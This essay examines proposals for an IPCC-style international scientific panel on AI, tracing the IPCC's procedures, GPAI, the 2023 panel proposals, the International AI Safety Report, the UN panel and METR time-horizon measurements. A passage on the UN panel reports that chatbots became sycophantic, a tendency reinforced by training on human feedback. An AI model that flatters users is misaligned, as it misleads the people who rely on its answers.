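# The debate over an international scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC

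## What does the UN climate panel (IPCC) do, and what would an AI version copy?

Since 2018, politicians, company leaders and researchers have proposed an international scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI), modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC is the United Nations body whose scientists review published climate research for governments. The AI panel would tell governments what the research shows, how sure researchers are and what they dispute, and would leave the decisions to governments.

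Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its assessments, which review existing research, and the IPCC does no research of its own. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, describes the reports as "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive". For example, IPCC authors can state how much warming a given quantity of emissions would cause, but they cannot tell a government to cut its emissions.

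The IPCC's members are 195 governments, not scientists. The governments meet about twice a year and elect a bureau of about 40 experts to lead each round of reports (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025, *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*). The permanent secretariat in Geneva has only 15 staff.

### How the IPCC makes a report

Governments decide whether the IPCC will produce a report. If they want one, experts draft an outline, and the governments then agree the report's scope, schedule and budget, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out. The outline is little more than chapter titles and a few bullet points, but delegates already argue over it. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, notes in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have opposed the term "fossil fuel" even at this stage.

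Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The bureau chooses among them for expertise and tries to balance regions, genders, and the mix of newcomers and veterans. The authors work in three groups, one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation, or ways to limit warming. They give priority to peer-reviewed papers but may also use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality themselves.

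Outside experts comment on the first draft. The authors then revise it and write a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will read. Both texts go out for a second round of comments, from experts and governments. Authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes all of them with the replies. Mistakes still get through. The 2007 report included a false prediction that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years, and *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* counts it among the events that led the IPCC to change its procedures.

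The IPCC's sixth round of reports, which ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and filled roughly 8,000 pages, according to *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues.

The last step is the approval session, which usually takes a week. Delegates go through the summary line by line, with the authors there to defend or reword each sentence. If a few delegations object, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many object, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group, a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. If the delegates can't reach a compromise, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

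Authors have leverage because the IPCC would face severe criticism if a change were made over their objections. De Pryck retells the experience of John Broome, a philosopher and IPCC author, who saw governments nearly delete a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached a deal by the next day.

Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, a weaker form of endorsement that involves no line-by-line discussion. The process typically takes five to seven years from scoping to approval.

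### How authors express certainty

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out two scales of fixed terms for IPCC authors in all three working groups to use when describing certainty. The confidence scale has five steps, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, from Canada in Changing Climate, explains that "likely", for example, means a probability of over 66%, but cautions that the boundaries are fuzzy.

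The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* on the physical science gave a *likely* range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C for the warming that humans had caused between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. *Likely* meant that the IPCC saw at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay inside the range. The same document called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet, with no probability attached. An official could therefore see that the cause was settled while the exact amount was still an estimate.

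### Why governments approve every line, and what it costs

The IPCC (2024) describes endorsement as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who write it, and as a source of the report's authority. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told governments at a UN summit in 2009 that they had approved the report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". A government that has accepted a sentence in front of 194 others cannot easily disown it later. Buck and colleagues observe that delegates in the UN climate negotiations usually do not question the approved summary, which leaves them free to argue about money and targets. De Pryck finds that most government comments also make the summary clearer, and that some check abstract statements against reality.

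Critics say that approval softens the findings. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* recounts the climate scientist Michael Mann's account of the 1995 report, when scientists and delegates from major oil-exporting countries spent two days debating whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable" or "discernible", and settled on the weaker word, "discernible". In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the idea behind a "carbon budget", which is the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before warming passes a given level. The references were approved, but *Changing climate change* says they were reportedly the last part of the summary to be agreed. In 2023 Finnish delegates wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected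 and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*.

These are the famous fights, so they probably overstate how often softening happens, but they do suggest where it happens. The physical findings survived, sometimes with a weaker adjective, and the trouble came when a sentence singled out a particular fuel or group of countries. De Pryck's examples from the 2014 report on mitigation fit this pattern. Governments fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, had worked. The chapters offer some protection, because governments do not rewrite them. It is harder to measure how much authors censor themselves because they know before the session which sentences will cause a row.

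The other standard complaint is delay. Drafting and two rounds of review take up most of the years-long process, while the line-by-line approval session takes only a week or two. Governments' control over the calendar has also mattered a great deal. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa reports that governments failed, for the sixth time in a row since 2024, to agree when the next three reports should appear. One camp wants all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them later.

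The case for waiting has some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the authors were not in place until August 2025, which leaves them less than three years on the fastest schedule. Of the four timetables she lists from the Addis Ababa meeting, the fastest would finish in September 2028 and the slowest ten months later, in July 2029. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off a decision on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said that work could go on, "but under very difficult conditions".

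### Two other models

The UN system has other scientific panels besides the IPCC. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), set up in 2012, does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Its authors draw on a wider range of sources, including the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities, and it forms and dissolves expert groups as topics come up. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also credit IPBES with a less detailed approval process than the IPCC's. That seems doubtful, because IPBES states in its guide to producing assessments that governments approve the summary line by line, normally in a contact group first.

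The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is a better candidate. The General Assembly created it in 1955, and 31 member states nominate its experts. Governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve the final reports. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) attributes the committee's lasting authority partly to its narrow remit, since it evaluates radiation and leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and UNSCEAR avoids economics, whereas AI changes quickly and affects trade and security.

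### Five choices for an AI panel

The three bodies differ on five points, and the founders of any AI panel have to settle each of them.

| Choice | IPCC | IPBES | UNSCEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Biodiversity, ecosystems and human well-being | Sources and effects of ionizing radiation only |
| Authors | Governments and observers nominate, an elected bureau selects | Expert groups for each topic, under a 25-member expert panel | Experts whom 31 states nominate |
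| Evidence | Mainly peer-reviewed papers | Peer-reviewed papers, other reports, Indigenous and local knowledge | Scientific research and data from governments |
| Approval | Governments, line by line | Governments, line by line | Governments comment but do not approve |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years, plus special reports | Topic by topic | As governments commission reports |

For AI, each of these involves a trade-off, and Pouget and colleagues discuss most of them. A panel that covers only advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) can move fast, but it may lose countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits. A wider remit brings those countries in but creates more room for disagreement. Independent scientists offer technical depth as authors, while governments are more likely to listen to a group that represents many countries and regions. A strict preference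 for peer-reviewed evidence would exclude much of the newest information, which AI companies hold privately and have commercial reasons to present selectively. Approval brings political support but has the drawback already described. A climate-style cycle of five to seven years looks far too slow for AI, and Velasco and colleagues call for faster reporting.

The choices also constrain one another. If 195 governments had to negotiate every line of a report on all of AI, they would probably struggle to produce a new one each year. Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single institution could meet all the demands, and recommend two reports: a broad one that governments help to write, and a quicker, independent one on advanced AI.

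In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes synthesizing evidence, which means gathering and weighing what researchers have found, from forming consensus, which means getting experts to work out what they can jointly affirm. He considers the International AI Safety Report, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the best synthesis available, and argues that nobody was forming consensus on AI when he wrote. The IPCC does both and also gets governments to agree. An AI panel could reproduce the IPCC's literature review faithfully and still lack the features that give IPCC reports their standing in negotiations.

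### The case for a shared account of the facts

The general argument for a panel is historical. The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, gave governments a common scientific basis for negotiating the 1992 UN climate convention. Later reports did the same for the Paris Agreement, and regulators have based radiation safety standards on UNSCEAR's findings. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate, biodiversity and radiation. It is encouraging that agreements followed assessments, but a handful of successes cannot show that governments would have failed to agree without the assessments. Pouget and colleagues also concede that later bodies of this kind have not gained the same traction as the IPCC.

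They also grant that agreeing on the facts does not guarantee cooperation, and the United States is the clearest example. In 2018 its delegates took part in the line-by-line approval of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated for the record that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from both the IPCC and IPBES in a memorandum titled *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

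## What was proposed from 2018 to 2023, and what was built?

The United States was also the main obstacle to the first attempt at an AI version of the IPCC, which Canada and France began in 2018. Canada held that year's presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and France took over the next year. On 7 June 2018, shortly before the G7 summit, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced the plan. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers from the two countries called for an "international study group" of government experts and outside specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would analyse technical and economic information about AI and had to be able to "work independently".

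That much resembled the IPCC, but by December the group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and its job had grown. According to the mandate published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, the panel would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members", much as governments commission reports from the IPCC. Unlike the IPCC, it would also "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", and its analysis was meant to guide AI policy.

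Canada and France added political conditions in May 2019. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists the values participants would have to commit to, including the protection of democratic institutions. A government can accept a finding about sea levels whatever its politics, but this commitment would have made the panel awkward for China to join. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union expressed interest, but the United States did not.

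### How the United States came in

Canada and France had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, where every member except the United States supported it. The Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hold back American innovation, according to an Associated Press report carried by Manufacturing Business Technology, *US Joins International AI Panel*. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) says Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach.

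The panel was then renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), apparently as a concession to bring the United States in. Brookings explains that the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. It treats the new name as a result of US membership, but *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) was already using the name in January 2020, when the United States was still the only G7 country that had not joined.

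The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China, whose companies he accused of trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance. He also said that US negotiators had worked to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". According to Brookings, Washington hoped to build a coalition that would isolate China. Washington also wanted the secretariat hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that already worked on AI policy.

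GPAI began with 15 founding members. By then it had little in common with the IPCC, which brings rival governments together.

### Why GPAI stayed weak

Brookings blames part of GPAI's trouble on its structure. Canada and France set up one centre in Montreal and another in Paris, and these oversaw nearly all the substantive work, including the expert group meant to fill the role of the IPCC's authors. Other members had no clear way to contribute and came to feel that the partnership belonged to its founders.

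GPAI's structure made it hard to raise money. Governments can pay dues to an international organisation fairly easily, but they find it nearly impossible to fund a centre that belongs to another government. To attract members, GPAI had also led countries to expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. As a result, staff turned over quickly. Brookings estimates that a similar new body would need at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. This is little compared with what countries spend on AI, but it would have to come out of other budgets.

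Brookings considers the confusion over GPAI's mission the most fundamental problem. The experts who joined expected to help make AI policy. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted that policy was their own business and that GPAI should produce practical tools for carrying it out. The public record supports this view. The December 2018 mandate included guiding policy, but in 2020 Kratsios promised that GPAI would not do so. Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents, and specialists who wanted results drifted towards them.

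GPAI had one clear success in nearly doubling its membership to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work. The combined partnership started with 44 countries, and the expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo would continue, according to the OECD (2024).

Brookings concludes that the UN should use existing organisations for AI and resist building a new one. GPAI's history only partly supports that. Two governments controlled its work and nobody paid for it, but a new body could avoid both of these design faults. GPAI is also not a good test of whether an IPCC for AI can work, because its members had chosen to work on practical tools instead of a regular assessment of the science.

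### Three proposals from 2023

The idea came back in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn heads of government's attention to AI. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined four bodies that might govern the most capable systems. One would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, another would spread access to the technology, and a third would bring researchers together to work on safety. The fourth, a Commission on Frontier AI, would be an intergovernmental body that convened experts to establish what is known about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The paper modelled it on the IPCC, the biodiversity panel IPBES and the scientific panel on the ozone layer.

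Ho and colleagues thought the commission worthwhile "in most circumstances" but warned that it might fail to build a consensus, because there was so little research on advanced AI and governments would try to bend the findings to their interests. They suggested that the commission could stimulate research with workshops and published research agendas. They also wanted a buffer between the experts and the politicians, but saw that this would conflict with broad representation, since the more governments took part, the harder it might be to agree on anything meaningful. If the commission proved too slow, they suggested less formal advisory panels with less political authority.

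On 19 October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection AI. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. They argued that lawmakers did not understand AI well enough to regulate it. The panel would tell lawmakers which models existed, what those models could do and how they might develop over the next three years. Computer scientists would lead it "rather than political appointees or diplomats" (Suleyman, 2023, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*). It would do no primary research and propose no policies.

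Suleyman and Schmidt said the IPCC worked the same way as their proposed International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). The IPAIS would have resembled the IPCC in relying on scientists, but unlike the IPCC, it would not have included governments.

Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a fuller list of principles. Its seven authors included Suleyman, Schmidt, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) restricted the panel to safety and security. It also gave the panel a more active role than the article had, helping to create measures of AI progress where none existed. The proposal left open who would pay for the panel, how it would be governed and how to win broad international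 support.

The three proposals answer the five questions facing any AI panel as follows.

| Choice | Ho and colleagues: Commission on Frontier AI | Suleyman and Schmidt: IPAIS article | Suleyman and colleagues: IPAIS principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Capabilities, risks and likely timelines | Safety and security only |
| Authors | Leading AI experts, with broad geographic representation in the governing bodies | Computer scientists and researchers | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society |
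| Evidence | Existing research, plus efforts to stimulate more | Company reporting and public information | Research and detailed company information, plus new benchmarks |
| Approval | A buffer between experts and governments, or IPCC-style approval if legitimacy matters most | No approval by governments | No approval by governments, with the governance structure left open |
| Frequency | Not fixed | "Regular" | "Regular" |

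Only Ho and colleagues seriously considered letting governments approve the text. The IPAIS proposal gave more attention to evidence. It expressed the hope that a trusted panel might persuade AI companies to share private information about their models before any law required it.

Several of the people designing the panel had a potential conflict of interest, because they led, or had led, companies that it would assess. Three of the eleven authors on the paper by Ho and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, and another worked at OpenAI. The "Impartial" paragraph of the IPAIS principles is about protecting companies' intellectual property so that they feel comfortable sharing information. A panel that depends on companies' goodwill for its data has a reason not to annoy them. None of this shows bad faith, and people without experience of these companies might have designed a panel that no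 company would talk to. But the principles call for independence from commercial bias without explaining how the panel would achieve it.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a report rather than found the IPAIS. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who had co-written the paper with Ho and colleagues, to lead the report. The result is close to that paper's fallback option, a scientific advisory group with little formal authority.

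A UK government press release says that bodies such as the IPCC inspired the guiding principles of the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The report resembles those bodies most clearly in its aims. Under its rules, the writers review existing research, state where experts agree and where they don't, and recommend no policies. They may cite work that has not been peer reviewed if its quality is high.

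The International AI Safety Report differs from IPCC reports in who controls the text. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the European Union, the United Nations and, since the first full edition, the OECD. Nominees need not be officials. In January 2025 Brazil's was a university computer scientist, Japan's worked for Sony and the American one came from the Department of Commerce. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts, but Bengio, as chair, has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. An adviser who still objects to the near-final draft may record a differing view in a footnote or an appendix, but cannot hold up the text as an IPCC delegation can.

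One adviser, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used this right in the interim report of May 2024. He found its tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) printed both complaints on a page headed "Differing views". The full editions of 2025 and 2026 list no such page in their contents. The writers may have dealt with objections earlier, or advisers may simply not have thought a formal dissent worth the trouble.

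This arrangement gives one person a great deal of power, and Bengio is well known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. A reader who shares Seoighe's complaint might suspect that the chair's views set the tone. It is some reassurance that two prominent sceptics of such warnings, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, have worked on the report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

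### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

The interim report took six months and drew on 75 experts. Bengio excluded companies from it to avoid conflicts of interest, and its reference list marks work by AI companies with an asterisk. But he invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full report, reasoning that companies do much of the relevant research. Reviewers of the next edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

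That edition, the first full one, appeared in January 2025 with 96 contributors, a little over a year after Bletchley. That was far faster than the IPCC, but the report was already out of date when it was published. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than its predecessors in programming and scientific reasoning. In a note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) admitted that he was among the experts who had until recently thought one of these results out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

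As chair, Bengio had the final say, so he could add the note at the last minute without waiting for governments to approve it. But the rules give the writers no right to see a company's internal data, so he could only pass on what OpenAI had chosen to announce. He wrote that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world. The IPAIS proposal was meant to solve this problem through trust, and the Safety Report has not solved it.

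To keep up, the team began publishing shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* between editions. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the first, on new capabilities and their implications for risk. In November Bengio and colleagues published a second, on technical safeguards and risk management.

The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026, with more than 100 contributors. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer models can complete much longer tasks. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments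 need this kind of information, and they depend heavily on companies' willingness to disclose it.

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops its predecessor's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues say that the change will help the report complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which covers those broader concerns. Bengio, who leads the Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The split makes sense, although it moves the Safety Report further from what Seoighe asked for in 2024.

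Every edition has had two weaknesses. Only about 30 countries nominate advisers, far fewer than belong to the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) called for greater global inclusion and a wider range of sources. The report also has no permanent host. Britain provides the secretariat and has agreed to continue until the participating countries find a suitable international host (UK government, 2025).

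### Why the 2026 edition does not name the United States

The 2025 edition lists 30 nominating countries. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 for the 2026 edition. Only the United States is missing from the new list.

The United States left late in the process. The July 2025 list of advisers in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, and the November update still referred to 30 countries. Bengio has confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department has not explained why, but a general retreat from international bodies seems a likelier reason than an objection to the text, since President Trump had ordered the US to withdraw from the IPCC only weeks before.

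Publication went ahead despite the refusal because it did not require any government's consent. American researchers still helped write the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. The practical loss is that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, no longer has an adviser, who would be expected to promote the findings there.

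## Is AI science too unlike climate science for the model to work?

The American refusal to sign was a political choice, and a later administration could reverse it. Other critics think an IPCC for AI would struggle even if every government supported it, because AI is too different from the climate as a subject of study. They point to the ethical questions AI raises, the companies that hold the evidence, the pace of change and the disagreement among experts.

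### Questions of value

Eline Chivot, in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* (2018), accepted that the IPCC model may suit climate science, "where there is an objective truth". But she argued that a panel could not resolve "unanswerable ethical questions" about how AI changes society, or tell countries how much economic disruption to accept in return for technological progress. She wanted the G7 to focus on joint research and faster adoption instead.

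Her description fits only part of the IPCC. Two of its three working groups study impacts and mitigation, which raise major questions about who bears the costs and how much weight to give future people. To deal with this, IPCC authors estimate what a temperature target would require and leave the choice of target to governments.

In Chivot's own example, too, how many lost jobs a country should tolerate is an ethical question, but whether AI is destroying jobs is a factual one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites research showing that employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concluded that the research is not yet conclusive. A labour minister would still have to decide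 what to do, but would know that the American result may not hold in other countries.

A milder version of Chivot's objection is more convincing, namely that a panel can assess subjects that involve values but tends to get into trouble when it does. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that the IPCC, in its current form, will find it hard to judge whether past climate policies worked, because government representatives approve its reports and earlier reports promoted some of the models that forecast cheap and easy climate policy. An AI panel would face questions like these from the start, without a large body of settled physics on which to build its reputation.

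In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio makes almost the opposite complaint to Chivot's. He thinks scientists can say a good deal about responsibility for AI, and that the UN panel avoided doing so. He starts with the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system, which referred to "human-defined objectives" until a 2023 revision dropped "human-defined". The EU's AI Act kept the newer wording on objectives but specified that a system "is designed" to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

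Salvaggio worries that the panel's wording makes AI's harms seem to arise on their own. For example, the panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or exaggerated flattery. He replies that companies strengthened this tendency when they trained chatbots on human feedback, and that executives then released the product. He would rather the panel followed the IPCC, which regularly reminds the world that human activity causes global warming.

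Salvaggio is right about the wording, which would be easy to fix. But he exaggerates when he calls the people responsible "effectively absent". The panel also wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". He even quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

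The IPCC is also an awkward model for what he wants. Its phrase "human activity" does not single anyone out, and its 2023 summary omitted a proposed line on fossil fuels that came closer. An AI panel that blamed particular harms on developers' training choices would be doing something governments have resisted at the IPCC.

### Evidence that companies hold

The IPCC relies mostly on public and academic research. AI researchers increasingly work in companies, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The share of people with new AI doctorates who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% by 2022, when over 70% went into industry. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable AI models and universities produced 15. The United Nations panel puts the private sector's share at 91% in 2025.

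Critics often conflate the complaint that nobody has peer reviewed this evidence with the complaint that nobody outside the company can see it. The lack of peer review is the smaller problem, because other researchers can still check an unreviewed paper if it comes with its data and code. The International AI Safety Report chooses unreviewed sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations, as Bommasani notes. These criteria are looser than the formal system, called GRADE, that public health researchers use to score evidence.

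Outside researchers cannot freely examine a company's internal tests. According to the UN panel, the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluations themselves, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. As a result, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The economic effects are also hard to study from outside. The panel wants developers to give national statistical offices more access so that these offices can measure AI's effect on jobs, wages and productivity.

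Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries as a remedy. A company would give the intermediary its test results, usage statistics and observations of harm, and the intermediary would remove or combine the commercially sensitive details before passing the information to scientists. Governments could encourage accurate disclosure with reporting requirements, or with "safe harbour" rules that protect companies that share information. Pouget and colleagues think the government AI safety institutes are well placed for the job, but participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a body independent of both government and industry.

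An intermediary would help with confidentiality, which is a real obstacle, but it would do less to stop companies that share data voluntarily from withholding their worst results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their systems' risks. Readers would also have to trust summaries of data they could not inspect. The proposal looks much stronger if companies have a legal duty to report, but a scientific panel cannot impose one.

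In the meantime, a panel has to use the evidence that exists. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the UN panel is inconsistent because it criticises developers for assessing themselves, then bases its claims about AI capabilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" without explaining how it corrects for the source. Their examples are benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and the estimate of how fast the tasks that AI agents can complete are growing.

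The second example is weak because that estimate comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation that runs its own tests and pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks. METR's figures are about as independent as any in the field, though "developer-adjacent" has some basis, since METR needs developers' cooperation to test models before release.

A better example is the panel's account of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. The panel reported that such models had discovered many unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It cites Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which used the model on its Firefox browser. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* complains that the panel ignored an April 2026 test in which the security company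 AISLE reproduced the flaws Anthropic had showcased, using eight freely downloadable models. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering it, so the test does not refute Anthropic's account. But it is relevant to how exceptional the model is, and a panel with a mandate to document disagreement should have mentioned it.

The panel could fix much of this by labelling its evidence. In a footnote on the number of chatbot users, it attributes the figures to the companies and adds that no provider publishes a comparable total. It could do the same throughout and rate its confidence on a fixed scale like the IPCC's, which Tucker and colleagues also recommend. With labels, officials would know how far to trust the published evidence, but not what companies have kept to themselves, so the objection still applies to the most advanced systems.

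### How fast the findings go out of date

The IPCC took nearly a decade to set up, counting from a 1980 meeting of climate scientists in Villach, Austria, and another two years to publish its first report. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* describes time as the biggest challenge for an AI equivalent.

The UN panel's figures give an idea of the problem. Its summary cites a study which found that the length of "certain software tasks" that leading AI systems can accomplish has been doubling every four to seven months. A chart later in the report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months at first and 4.6 months since October 2024. If something doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months:

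| Time elapsed | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Six years | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

If an agent can manage a one-hour task when work starts on a six-year assessment, then on the slower trend agents would manage tasks of about 1,250 hours, or some seven months of full-time work, by the time the assessment came out. On the faster trend they would manage tasks that take more than a century of full-time work, a result so large that the calculation should not be treated as a forecast.

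An AI agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, at which the agent has an estimated 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR first estimates the human time for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

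A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The UN panel limited its claim to "certain software tasks", but neither its summary nor its chart caption mentions the 50% success rate, which an official would surely want to know.

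The trend is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than those of older ones. The correction cut some recent figures by up to 20%. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

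METR is also running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, or between 16 and 28 months at the panel's rates, so AI systems would pass the limit of reliable measurement long before a six-year assessment was finished.

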